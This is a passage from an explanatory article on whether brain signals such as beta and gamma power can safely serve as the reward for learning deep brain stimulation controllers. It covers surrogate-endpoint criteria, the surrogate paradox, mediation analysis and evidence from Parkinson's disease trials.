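Comparing patients by how well the drugs suppressed their premature beats would have wrongly suggested that suppression was protective. In data from this trial and its successor, patients whose beats were easy to suppress had about a 40% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, even though using encainide or flecainide to suppress the beats raised that risk.

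The death counts have at least two possible explanations. Premature beats may only be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them does nothing and the drugs cause harm in some other way. Or suppressing the beats may help a little, but the drugs may cause more harm in some other way. The beats would be a poor reward in either case, but they are a mediator only if the second explanation is correct.

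### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989) proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A variable is a surrogate endpoint if a valid test of whether treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome.

Prentice turned this definition into two conditions. He wrote them for the rate at which an event such as death occurs over time, but for a score like walking ability they become:

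- *P*(*y* | *m*, *u*) = *P*(*y* | *m*). Once we know the signal, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome.
- *P*(*y* | *m*) ≠ *P*(*y*). The signal tells us something about the outcome.

Later statisticians usually list four criteria, adding that the treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

The equation is the hard part to satisfy. It requires patients with and without stimulation to walk equally well on average if their beta power has followed the same course. They won't if stimulation also affects walking in a way that bypasses beta power. Prentice gives the example of tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival, which fails if one of the treatments has life-threatening toxic effects.

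A yes-or-no surrogate can also miss differences in risk within each category. Prentice considers using a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it excludes carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with advanced cancer face the same risk. These requirements conflict. The reward in Gao's study has a similar problem because it records only whether beta amplitude has reached a threshold. To meet Prentice's equation, patients below the threshold would have to do equally well with and without stimulation, and so would patients above it. If stimulation moves a patient's beta amplitude from just above the threshold to far above it, or the reverse, the patient's function may change while the surrogate stays the same.

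Researchers can contradict the equation with data but cannot easily confirm it, because they have to show that no treatment effect remains after they account for the surrogate, and a small trial will often miss a remaining effect. Molenberghs et al. (2002) also point out that Prentice's conditions match his own definition only when the endpoints are binary. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept. He cites a large trial in which the treated group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but did not have the expected reduction in deaths from coronary heart disease.

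A biomarker can also meet the definition and still be a poor reward, because the definition concerns whether treatments differ, whereas a controller has to identify which setting is better. Suppose a patient moves best when beta power is at its healthy level and worse when it is higher or lower, and stimulation affects movement only through beta power. Beta power could then satisfy the equation, but a controller that kept lowering it would eventually make the patient's movement worse.

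### Surrogates that are not mediators

A signal can meet Prentice's conditions without causing the outcome. For example, BIS does not cause unconsciousness, but it could in principle be an adequate surrogate if propofol is the only drug a controller can give and propofol changes BIS only by changing the brain state that also determines awareness. Whether BIS is adequate therefore depends on what the controller can do, since a muscle relaxant offers another way to change BIS.

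A reward can be safe without proof of mediation if designers can show that every action available to the controller affects the signal only through the patient's condition. This is difficult to show for a brain stimulator, because its current acts directly on the oscillating neurons and may change their rhythm without changing the disease. If the oscillation causes the symptom, however, suppressing it directly is one way to treat the patient.

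Meeting the criteria doesn't prove mediation either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same beta power is different from setting everyone's beta power to the same value.

### The surrogate paradox

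Even a real mediator can be a bad reward. Suppose that each unit of an unwanted oscillation lowers a patient's score on a scale of function by 0.4 points. Stimulation that reduces the oscillation by 10 units then raises the score by 4 points. But if the same current also spreads to neighbouring nerve fibres and this lowers the score by 6 points, the patient ends up 2 points worse off even though the signal improved.

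Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate helps the patient, yet the treatment harms the patient. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* cites the heart drugs as a notable example and adds that the usual tests of a surrogate do not fully rule out the paradox.

A controller rewarded for lowering the oscillation can increase the patient's loss by raising the current. If both the benefit and the harm are proportional to the current, doubling it lowers the oscillation by 20 units, with a benefit of 8 points and a harm of 12. This doubles both the controller's reward and the patient's net loss, which is now 4 points. Accurate recording would not prevent this, because the oscillation really does fall.

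### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis tries to measure the gain of 4 and the loss of 6 separately. Let *u* be 1 with stimulation on and 0 with it off. The oscillation is *m*(1) with stimulation and *m*(0) without it, and *y*(*u*, *m*) is the patient's function for a given combination of stimulation and oscillation. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define three quantities, here in the notation for a stimulator:

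- The total effect is *y*(1, *m*(1)) − *y*(0, *m*(0)).
- The indirect effect is *y*(*u*, *m*(1)) − *y*(*u*, *m*(0)). The stimulation stays the same, and only the oscillation changes.
- The direct effect is *y*(1, *m*(*u*)) − *y*(0, *m*(*u*)). The oscillation stays the same, and only the stimulation changes.

If the patient starts with an oscillation of 30 and a function score of 50, the example gives these scores:

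| | Oscillation at 30, its level without stimulation | Oscillation at 20, its level with stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation off | 50 | 54 |
| Stimulation on | 44 | 48 |

The indirect effect is 48 − 44 = 4, the direct effect is 44 − 50 = −6, and the total effect is −2. In an ordinary trial, researchers can observe only the 50 and the 48. To observe the 44, they would have to stimulate the patient while keeping the oscillation at its untreated level, and to observe the 54, they would have to lower the oscillation without stimulation.

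Researchers often estimate the missing scores by fitting two linear equations, *m* = *a* + *bu* and *y* = *c* + *du* + *gm*. The indirect effect is then the product *bg*, here (−10) × (−0.4) = 4, and the direct effect is *d*, here −6. If the direct harm were 4 points instead of 6, the total effect would be zero even though the oscillation would still be a mediator. A trial that finds no overall benefit therefore does not rule out mediation.

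The two equations assume that lowering the oscillation helps equally with stimulation on and off. If lowering it by one unit improved the outcome by 0.4 points with stimulation off but only 0.3 with it on, the indirect effect would be 4 points in one condition and 3 in the other. Imai and his co-authors handle this case by adding a term for the product of *u* and *m*.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines a related quantity, the controlled direct effect, which compares outcomes with stimulation on and off while holding the mediator at one chosen value for everyone. This is closer to what a laboratory could measure, because researchers do not need to know what each patient's oscillation would have been under the other condition.

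### Why randomizing the stimulation is not enough

Estimating these effects requires an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. First, the treatment must be as good as random among patients with the same starting characteristics. Second, the level of the mediator must be as good as random among patients with the same starting characteristics and the same treatment. Randomly switching stimulators on or off guarantees the first part but not the second, because researchers have not randomized the oscillation.

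Suppose the oscillation has no effect on function. Half the patients have taken their medication, which lowers the oscillation by 10 units and separately improves function by 4 points. Stimulation also lowers the oscillation by 10 units but does not change function. Researchers randomize the stimulation and do not record the medication.

In both the stimulated and the unstimulated group, patients whose oscillation is 10 units lower score 4 points better on function. The linear equations therefore give *g* = −0.4. Since stimulation lowers the oscillation by 10 units, the analysis gives an indirect benefit of 4 points. The total effect is zero, so it also gives a direct harm of 4 points. Both results are false, and a larger trial would only make them look more certain.

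Recording the medication would solve this problem. A common cause of mediator and outcome is harder to deal with when the stimulation itself changes it. For example, stimulation might improve sleep, and better sleep might both lower the next day's oscillation and help the patient move. Imai and his co-authors show that their method cannot adjust for such a cause, even when researchers have measured it. Other methods can, but they need further assumptions, such as that the direct effect of treatment doesn't depend on the level of the mediator.

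Randomizing the mediator in a separate experiment does not enforce the missing part of the assumption either, as *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) reports from work by Robins and Richardson. The assumption concerns the levels the mediator reaches on its own during treatment, but the experiment replaces those levels with assigned ones.

In *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) studied trials that randomize only the treatment. For a mediator and an outcome that each take two values, they calculated the full range of average indirect effects that fit the data. The range always includes zero, so without further assumptions such a trial can't show whether the path through the mediator helps or harms.

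Sensitivity analysis shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. Researchers recalculate the indirect effect assuming unmeasured common causes of different strengths, and find how strong one must be to change their conclusion. If a slight influence of mood or alertness would be enough, they have little reason to trust the result. The version that Imai and his co-authors proposed in 2010 covers only common causes present before treatment, so it would not cover the sleep example.

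### Conditions that exclude the paradox

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, examined when the effect on a surrogate can be trusted to predict the effect on the outcome. He also proposed three questions for judging whether a surrogate might mislead, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists:

1. Might the treatment harm the patient through a route that bypasses the surrogate?
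2. Might the surrogate and the outcome be associated because of a common cause?
3. Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whom the surrogate affects?

If the answer to all of these questions is "probably not", researchers can have more confidence in the surrogate. The answers depend partly on judgement. For DBS, a harmful bypass is hard to dismiss because too much current causes side effects.

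Average effects can mislead when stimulation changes the oscillation in some patients and the oscillation affects function in others. Suppose that stimulation lowers the oscillation by 20 units in half of the patients, whose function does not depend on it. In the other half, each unit of oscillation lowers function by 0.8 points, but stimulation leaves the oscillation unchanged. On average, stimulation lowers the oscillation by 10 units, and each unit lowers function by 0.4 points. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted gain of 4 points, but no patient improves. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) gives a more extreme example in which, on average, a treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2, but the indirect effect is −0.2.

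The paradox cannot occur if stimulation never raises a patient's oscillation, a lower oscillation never makes a patient worse, and stimulation never harms a patient when the oscillation is held constant. Under these conditions, *y*(1, *m*(1)) is at least as good as *y*(0, *m*(1)) because the direct effect does no harm, and *y*(0, *m*(1)) is at least as good as *y*(0, *m*(0)) because the oscillation has stayed the same or fallen. Stimulation therefore leaves no patient worse off.

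These conditions are stricter than necessary, because a small direct harm is acceptable if the benefit through the mediator is larger. Some statisticians, including Yin, Liu and colleagues in *Novel criteria to exclude the surrogate paradox and their optimalities*, have looked for the weakest conditions that still exclude the paradox. Weaker conditions are easier to meet, but researchers still need evidence about the routes by which stimulation affects the outcome.

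The answers also depend on which outcome researchers choose. If *y* is stiffness alone, slurred speech does not count as a harmful bypass, because it does not change *y*. Beta power could then pass every test for stiffness and still be a poor reward for a patient who wants to be understood when speaking. Studies that validate a reward should therefore measure several clinical outcomes, particularly those that the current is likely to worsen.

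### Experiments that would validate a reward

Researchers can't tell from randomizing the stimulation alone whether the oscillation mediates its effect, so they also have to change the oscillation. The table gives the change in function that each experiment should produce in three hypothetical cases. In the middle case, stimulation improves the patient's function by 4 points through a route unrelated to the oscillation.

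| Experiment | Mediator with no other route | Mere correlate | Mediator with a harmful bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulate, which lowers the oscillation by 10 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| Lower the oscillation by 10 without the current | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Raise the oscillation by 10 without the current | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Stimulate, but hold the oscillation at its untreated level | 0 | +4 | −6 |

Stimulation alone cannot show whether the oscillation is a mediator or only a correlate, because the gain is 4 in either case. Lowering the oscillation without applying the current distinguishes the two, but it does not reveal the harm that the current causes through pathways that bypass the oscillation, so researchers need both experiments.

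#### Changing the signal in both directions

If lowering an oscillation relieves a symptom, raising it should usually make the symptom worse. A result in only one direction may have another explanation. Almost any strong disturbance might worsen fine movement, so an experiment that raised the oscillation and slowed the hand would be weak evidence by itself. Deliberately making a patient worse is acceptable only if the effect is mild and brief, which limits the outcomes researchers can study. They could reasonably risk slowing a patient's finger tapping for a minute, but not causing a relapse of depression.

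The amygdala signal in the UCSF depression case has not passed such a test. The team lowered gamma power by stimulating a site where stimulation could have improved the patient's mood in other ways, and the published account describes no attempt to change gamma power independently.

#### Using different means

Any method of changing an oscillation may have side effects. The designs of Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto explicitly assume that manipulating the mediator affects the outcome only through the mediator. They add that participants often need to be unaware of the manipulation. Neurofeedback, in which patients watch their own signal and try to lower it, uses no electrical current but has the same problem, since a patient might lower the signal by relaxing or sitting still, which could itself affect the outcome.

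Different methods of lowering the oscillation are likely to have different side effects. If medication, neurofeedback and stimulation at another site each lower the oscillation by 10 units and improve function by about 4 points, the oscillation is the simplest explanation. This evidence is less convincing if the methods share a side effect, such as making the patient more alert. If the improvements are instead 7, 0 and −2 points, most of the effect must come from something else.

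#### Blocking the path

The last experiment in the table is the hardest to carry out but the most informative about whether stimulation works through routes other than the oscillation. Researchers stimulate as usual and use another intervention to hold the oscillation at its pre-stimulation level. If the benefit disappears, it must have depended on the change in the oscillation, but if it remains, stimulation works in some other way.

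Imai's crossover design reverses the order. In the example, researchers first stimulate the patient and record an oscillation of 20 and a function score of 48. They then switch the stimulation off and use another method to bring the oscillation to 20, which gives a score of 54. The direct effect is 48 − 54 = −6. An ordinary comparison of stimulation on and off gives a total effect of −2, so the indirect effect is −2 − (−6) = 4. The effect of the first period has to fade before the second begins, and the other method must not affect function except through the oscillation.

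In the parallel design, researchers randomly assign people to one of two experiments. The first randomizes only the stimulation, while the second randomizes both the stimulation and the level of the oscillation. This design measures the oscillation's effect on function both with and without stimulation, unlike a pair of separate studies in which one links stimulation to the oscillation and the other links the oscillation to function. An exact estimate of the indirect effect still requires that the direct effect not depend on the level of the oscillation.

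Nobody can set a brain oscillation as precisely as the examples suggest. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto also describe encouragement designs, in which researchers randomly nudge people towards a level of the mediator instead of imposing it. A rhythmic sound could be the nudge if it lowered the oscillation in some patients. The results would apply mainly to the people who respond to the nudge, who may not be the patients who most need treatment.

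#### Looking for a dose-response relation

Researchers can also test several levels of the signal. If each unit of the signal lowers the clinical score by 0.4 points, reducing the signal by 5, 10 and 15 units should raise the score by 2, 4 and 6 points when nothing else changes. A plot of the score gains against the signal reductions would also show where further suppression stops helping.

A good test varies the signal while holding the current constant. For example, two pulse patterns might use the same current but suppress the oscillation by different amounts. If function improves more with the pattern that suppresses the oscillation more, the result favours mediation. If function is the same with both patterns, the current is probably helping in some other way. Raising the current in steps is not enough, because a stronger current will have stronger effects through every route at once.

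#### Comparing effects across trials

When several trials have measured both the signal and the outcome, researchers can plot each trial's effect on the signal against its effect on the outcome to see whether treatments that improve the signal more also help patients more. Because each effect comes from a randomized comparison, differences between individual patients cannot create it, as unrecorded medication did above.

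A treatment's effect on a surrogate is often more weakly related to its effect on the clinical outcome than expected. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* considers trials of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. These trials commonly use progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, as a surrogate. The drugs' effects on progression-free survival had a correlation of only 0.42 with their effects on overall survival (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.81). The article suggests that the surrogate misses the drugs' longer-term effects. A brain signal recorded for a few hours could similarly miss a benefit or harm that takes months to appear.

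This method needs many trials, but few have been done on closed-loop stimulation. Five or six small trials could rule out a very poor signal but not establish a good one.

Clinicians already use beta power to control adaptive stimulators, but they set the limits of the current by examining the patient, so they have checked the patient's function at both ends of the permitted range. Beta power can be good enough for moving between two acceptable currents even if it is only a correlate. A learning controller needs stronger evidence, such as these experiments provide, if it can choose settings at which nobody has examined the patient.

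### Settings that only a search would find

Even a full set of validation experiments applies only to the treatments tested. Prentice wrote that a surrogate's suitability depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but not drugs that lower cholesterol. He allowed that evidence for one treatment could extend to closely related ones. For a stimulator, each combination of frequency, amplitude and pulse pattern is in effect a separate treatment, and it is not obvious which combinations are closely related.

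Suppose the fall in the oscillation is proportional to the current, as before, but the direct harm grows with the square of the current. At full current the patient gains 4 points and loses 6. At half the current the oscillation falls by 5 units, which gains 2 points, while the harm is only 1.5, so the patient is half a point better off. A study of currents up to this level would find that stimulation lowered the signal and improved function at every current it tested. A controller rewarded for lowering the signal would still move to full current if it could, leaving the patient 2 points worse off than without stimulation.

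The signal can also leave the tested range. Researchers might establish the effect of 0.4 points per unit by moving patients from a diseased level to a healthy one. The controllers that Carter, Gupta and their colleagues simulated pushed their signals more than 40% below the healthy level, where that figure may no longer apply.

Rare exceptions matter more when a controller searches for reward. Imagine a controller with 31 settings, like Gupta's. At 30 of them, the oscillation falls by between 1 and 10 units, spread evenly, and function improves by 0.4 points per unit. At the remaining setting, the oscillation falls by 12 units and function does not change. Across all 31 settings, the correlation between the two effects is still about 0.75. A setting chosen at random would usually help the patient, but a controller that maximizes the fall in the oscillation will settle on the only one that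 doesn't improve function.

Designers can restrict a controller to settings at which researchers have measured both the signal and the patient's function. However, this restriction could exclude good settings that no clinician would have tried, and finding those is one reason to use a learning controller. To allow a wider search without relying on an untested relation between the signal and function, researchers would have to measure function at each new group of settings before the controller could use them for routine treatment.

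## Beta power in Parkinson's disease as a test case

Beta power has the strongest case of any brain signal for use as a stimulator's reward. Commercial devices already use it to adjust stimulation, and researchers have studied it in people with Parkinson's disease for more than twenty years. Most of their evidence concerns slowness of movement (bradykinesia). They know less about how beta power relates to tremor or to freezing of gait, in which a walking person suddenly cannot take a step. Studies of slowness often exclude patients whose tremor would interfere with the measurements.

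### How closely beta power follows slowness

In *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology*, Feldmann, Lofredi and colleagues (2022) recorded beta power with the Percept stimulator while raising the current in steps of half a milliamp. The patients had taken no medication for at least 12 hours. At each step they rested, then tapped their fingers in 10-second blocks while a motion sensor measured their speed. The researchers discarded six of 19 recordings because of artifacts and three more because the patients mainly had tremor, leaving recordings from 10 subthalamic nuclei.

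| Current | Beta activity, as a share of total signal power | Tapping speed, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 4.31% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 mA | 4.09% | 1.24 |
| 1.0 mA | 2.27% | 1.44 |
| 1.5 mA | 1.53% | 1.76 |
| 2.0 mA | 1.17% | 2.15 |
| 2.5 mA | 1.12% | 2.10 |
| Off again | 4.64% | 1.24 |

Low-beta power (13 to 20 Hz) explained about half of the variance in movement speed. That is a close relationship for a brain signal and a behaviour, but the current changed both, so the result cannot show that patients sped up because their beta power fell. In the last row, beta activity had returned to its starting level, yet patients still tapped 24% faster than at first, which suggests another influence, perhaps practice or a lingering effect of the current.

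The top of the current range matters most for a controller that keeps searching for reward. Between 2.0 and 2.5 milliamps, beta activity fell slightly further, but tapping became no faster. Fewer patients reached the higher current because the researchers stopped increasing it when side effects appeared, so the plateau in tapping speed is uncertain. If it is real, a controller rewarded for lowering beta would still receive more reward at the higher current.

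In *Subthalamic beta dynamics mirror Parkinsonian bradykinesia months after neurostimulator implantation*, Steiner, Neumann and colleagues (2017) found that beta power rose as patients' movements slowed. Nine patients repeatedly rotated a handle as fast and as far as they could for 30 seconds. Movement normally suppresses beta power, but the suppression faded as the patients tired and their rotations became slower and smaller, which is typical of Parkinson's disease. In all but one patient, beta power rose most in the repetitions in which movement slowed most. Changes in the size of the movements showed no such pattern within patients. Stimulation cannot explain the relation between beta power and slowing, because the researchers switched it off at least 30 minutes before the task.

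In this study, slower movement may have caused the rise in beta power rather than resulted from it. If movement suppresses beta power, slower movement may suppress it less. The team also excluded patients whose beta power did not respond to movement, so the result may not apply to all patients.

Beta power is a much weaker guide to which of two patients is worse off. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, it explains only about 17% to 20% of the differences in symptom severity between patients. It can still track symptoms closely within each patient. Suppose one patient's beta power falls from 10 to 5 when she moves well, and another's falls from 40 to 20. The second patient is then moving well at a reading of 20, which is twice the reading at which the first moves badly. A reward based on beta power therefore needs to be scaled separately for each patient.

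Some patients may have no usable signal. Koeglsperger and colleagues report raised activity between 8 and 30 Hz on both sides of the brain in 65% of patients in the ADAPT-PD trial. Other studies have detected beta activity in 78% to 95% of patients off medication, while recordings during surgery showed it on both sides in only 47% of 91 patients. These figures vary partly because studies define the band differently and surgery temporarily affects the tissue.

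### Raising beta activity in patients

Researchers have to change beta oscillations to learn whether they slow movement. Werner, Schnitzler and Hirschmann (2025), in *Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation in the Beta Frequency Range*, did this with their patients' own stimulators. Therapeutic stimulation usually runs at about 130 Hz and lowers beta power. The team instead stimulated the left subthalamic nucleus of 14 patients at 10, 16, 20, 26 and 30 Hz, repeatedly switching the current on for five seconds and off for three. The patients stayed on their usual medication and tapped as fast as possible with the right index finger, which the left side of the brain controls.

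Meanwhile, the researchers recorded activity in the cortex by magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They measured the relative difference in beta power between the hemispheres with the index (*L* − *R*)/(*L* + *R*), where *L* and *R* are the power on the left and right. If both sides have a power of 10, the index is 0. If the left rises to 12, the index becomes 2/22, or about 0.09.

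Stimulation shifted beta power towards the left hemisphere and slowed tapping by an average of 6.67 taps a minute. Patients with a larger shift slowed more (correlation −0.63). Even without stimulation, patients whose beta power was more concentrated in the left hemisphere tapped more slowly, so stimulation exaggerated an existing pattern.

The recording was unusually well protected against artifact. The rise in power outlasted each burst of current by about 400 milliseconds, whereas an electrical artifact disappears when the current stops. The rise also stayed near 15 Hz whatever stimulation frequency the researchers used, and it was not synchronized with the pulses. The cortex was apparently responding with its own rhythm rather than following the rhythm of the stimulation.

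The reason tapping slowed is less clear. All five stimulation frequencies were between 10 and 30 Hz, and they slowed tapping to a similar degree. Perhaps each did so by raising beta power, but a current that pulses on and off every few seconds might disturb tapping at any frequency. Repeating the procedure at 50 Hz would have helped to separate these explanations. In an earlier experiment, stimulation at 20 Hz slowed patients' tapping compared with both no stimulation and stimulation at 50 Hz, which partly addresses this question.

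With so few patients, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.9. It could also arise because electrodes closer to the relevant fibres produce both a larger shift in beta power and more slowing, without either causing the other. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that some unknown mechanism might have caused both changes. They also did not record from the subthalamic nucleus, so they cannot tell whether the slowing began in the cortex or deeper in the brain. The usual kind of stimulator records the deeper signal, which does not always match the cortical signal. Some studies have found that patients with more beta power in the cortex have milder symptoms.

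Results from other methods make it more likely that beta power plays a causal role in slowed movement. Werner and colleagues cite experiments in which weak alternating current, applied through the scalp at beta frequencies, slowed movement in healthy people. They also cite a study in which the sedative zolpidem reduced the difference in beta power between the hemispheres and improved movement in people with Parkinson's disease. Zolpidem has many other effects, and scalp stimulation reaches more than one circuit. But these methods are unlikely to share all of their side effects, and slowness changed in the expected direction each time.

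### Raising beta activity in rats

Werner and colleagues point out that their method cannot easily prove that beta plays a causal role but could disprove it, because a strong rise in beta without any slowing of movement would be strong evidence against such a role. An experiment in rats had already produced something like that result. In *Beta Frequency Oscillations in the Subthalamic Nucleus*, Swan, Schulte and colleagues (2019) delivered bursts of five pulses to the subthalamic nucleus 15, 20 or 25 times a second to copy the firing of neurons in people with the disease. They also used a computer model of the basal ganglia to search for an irregular pattern that produced as much beta activity as possible. As controls, they used steady stimulation at 15, 20, 25 and 225 Hz.

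The burst patterns produced more beta activity than the steady low frequencies in neurons downstream of the subthalamic nucleus and in the motor cortex. The researchers then tested healthy rats on five tasks, including letting go of a bar, exploring an enclosure and reaching for food. They also tested rats that had lost dopamine neurons and received levodopa, a drug that replaces dopamine. They detected no harm to movement from any of the patterns.

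The controls are better than Werner's, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Each test used three to nine animals, often five. With five animals tested on and off stimulation, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.7 standard deviations. The slowing in Werner's patients was 0.57 standard deviations, and an effect of that size in five rats would reach significance less than one time in five.

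The tests were also insensitive, and neither was designed to detect a change as small as slightly slower finger tapping. The bar test reveals a deficit mainly in rats that have lost more than 90% of the relevant dopamine neurons, and the stepping test reveals one only when dopamine in the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, has fallen by at least 80%. The rats received stimulation on one side for several minutes at a time, whereas patients live with raised beta activity for years. A rhythm that impairs movement in a diseased network may also be harmless in a healthy one. The levodopa-treated rats partly address this last objection, but each test included only three of them.

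Swan and colleagues overstate their conclusion in their significance statement, where they write that beta oscillations are not causally related to these symptoms. Their full title claims only that the oscillations are not sufficient for the symptoms, and a cause can contribute to a symptom without being enough to produce it alone.

They also describe an earlier experiment that is harder to reconcile with a leading role for beta. Healthy rats given a drug that blocks dopamine receptors immediately had trouble starting to move, but beta power in their sensorimotor cortex did not rise until the fourth day. A controller relying on that signal would have missed the akinesia for the first three days. The recording came from the cortex, so beta activity in the subthalamic nucleus might have changed earlier. Sudden blockade may also differ from the slow loss of dopamine in the disease. Even so,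 the result suggests that movement can be impaired without a rise in cortical beta power.

### A partial cause

These findings are compatible if beta activity accounts for only part of the slowness. Suppose losing dopamine lowers a patient's movement score by 20 points, 5 of them through beta oscillations and 15 through other routes. Blocking dopamine would then lower the score by 15 points at once, before beta power rose. Raising beta power in a healthy animal would lower its score by at most 5 points, which a small experiment could miss. Raising it in patients would slow them a little, as Werner and colleagues observed.

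The split between 5 and 15 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. But if the oscillation causes only part of the slowness, beta power can be a mediator and still be a poor measure of success. A controller that completely suppressed the oscillation and affected nothing else would earn the full reward while 15 of the 20 points remained. Therapeutic stimulation probably relieves some of the remaining slowness in other ways, which beta power would not reflect. Two settings could therefore lower beta power equally but differ greatly in how well the patient moves.

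### A beta-driven controller judged by patients' diaries

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the main results of ADAPT-PD, the largest daily-life test of stimulation driven by beta power. The trial enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Those who tolerated both the single-threshold and dual-threshold modes spent 30 days on each in random order, while those who tolerated only one tried only that mode. The researchers evaluated 40 people on the dual-threshold mode and 35 on the single-threshold mode.

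The outcome used to judge the device was on-time without troublesome dyskinesia, meaning the hours when symptoms are under control and involuntary movements are not troublesome. Patients recorded these hours in a diary. The controller had no access to the diary and was not rewarded based on its entries, so the outcome was held out in the sense that matters most here.

To meet the goal, a patient had to lose less than two hours of on-time a day compared with continuous stimulation, and the trial needed only half of the participants to meet it. In the dual-threshold mode 91% did, and in the single-threshold mode 79% did. These percentages can include patients who got somewhat worse. In the dual-threshold mode, according to Koeglsperger and colleagues, 22 patients had more on-time than before and 13 had less. Only about four of 40 can have missed the goal, so most of those 13 must have met it.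 In the single-threshold mode, 13 patients did better and 16 did worse.

The researchers also set the two-hour limit after the fact. The original limit was one standard deviation, and whether the new one is stricter depends on how much on-time varied. Either way, a limit set in advance would be more convincing because nobody could have chosen it to fit the results.

On average, adaptive stimulation added about 1.4 hours of on-time a day compared with continuous stimulation, with a standard deviation of 3 hours. Koeglsperger and colleagues place this gain near the lower end of what patients would find worthwhile. They compare it with the three to five hours people often gain when they first receive a stimulator or a similar treatment. Because the comparison with continuous stimulation was not blinded, expectation may account for part of the gain. The share of patients who met the goal did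 not differ significantly between the two adaptive modes.

About 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries recorded worse on-time with it. They may have valued something the diaries omit, such as steadier symptoms or fewer side effects at awkward moments, or they may have liked having the newer treatment. A researcher would have rated the controller more highly by patient preference than by on-time, and neither measure is clearly the right one.

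ADAPT-PD provides little evidence about beta power as a reward, because its stimulation rule was fixed and could not search for new settings. It also does not show that patients benefited because the current followed their beta power. Researchers could test this by giving patients a current that varies just as much but follows a recording from another day. If those patients did equally well, the benefit would come from varying the current or lowering it on average, not from responding to brain activity as it happens.

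### A patient who moved well with higher beta power

In ADAPT-PD, the controller was meant to improve beta power and movement together. In *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the two did not seem to improve together. The only participant was a man in his sixties who took no medication for the disease because it gave him dyskinesia. He spent four weeks at home on adaptive stimulation and then four weeks on continuous stimulation, without knowing which he was receiving. Only the left side of his brain received adaptive stimulation, which could vary the current between 2.2 and 2.9 milliamps, compared with his usual setting of 2.8.

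Each afternoon the patient pressed two levers alternately with his index and middle fingers for 30 seconds, as fast and regularly as he could. He completed 25 tests in each period. His right hand, which the left side of the brain controls, scored an average of 81.2 with adaptive stimulation and 76.4 with continuous stimulation. Tremor appeared in 7% of the tests with adaptive stimulation and 28% with continuous stimulation. Even so, his daytime beta power was higher with adaptive stimulation, probably because he received about 7.5% less current on average.

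If the hand scores are right, a controller rewarded only for low beta power would have ranked these two treatments in the wrong order. But the scores may be wrong, because they varied so much from day to day that the 4.8-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors, and a movement examination at the end of each period gave similar results for both treatments. The patient also tried the treatments in only one order, and his scores slowly declined during the second period, so adaptive stimulation may have looked better partly because it came first. A general decline is less likely, however, because his left hand did not change, and the side of the brain that controls it received the same continuous stimulation throughout.

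This is weak evidence that adaptive stimulation was better, and somewhat stronger evidence that moderately higher beta power did this man no obvious harm. If a device delivers more current when beta rises and less when it falls, the timing and duration of high beta may also matter more than its average level, and a reward computed from the average would not measure either.

### Gamma activity that the stimulator creates

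In *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2023) implanted three patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus and over the sensorimotor cortex, and asked each which symptom still bothered them most. They then searched a wide range of frequencies, with the stimulation on, for the activity that best predicted that symptom, rather than assuming that beta was the best signal.

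Without stimulation or medication, four of the five hemispheres studied had a beta peak. During therapeutic stimulation, however, beta power reliably tracked symptoms at home in only one of the five. This may be because stimulation leaves little beta activity to vary with symptoms. In Feldmann's measurements, stimulation at 2 milliamps reduced beta activity to about a quarter of its unstimulated level. A signal that works well for deciding whether to stimulate may therefore work badly for adjusting stimulation that has already suppressed it.

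The search instead selected gamma activity at half the stimulation frequency, a peak that arises when neurons lock onto every second pulse, as described earlier. Oehrn and colleagues measured prediction on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gamma activity scored 0.75, and adding beta power raised this only to 0.76. High gamma activity accompanied excessive movement, such as dyskinesia, so the device lowered the current when gamma was high and raised it when gamma was low.

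The researchers then compared this arrangement with each patient's best continuous setting, in blinded blocks of several days that added up to a month on each. All three patients spent less time with their most bothersome symptom, and the opposite symptom did not get worse. Wrist monitors confirmed the improvement in the two patients whose symptoms affected their arms. The published trial, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024), included four men and again found better movement and quality of life. *Stimulation-Entrained Gamma-Driven Adaptive DBS Improves Motor Diary Reports* (Hammer, Cernera and colleagues, 2025) describes a later blinded comparison using a validated diary, in which two men gained 2.2 and 1.7 hours of good on-time a day.

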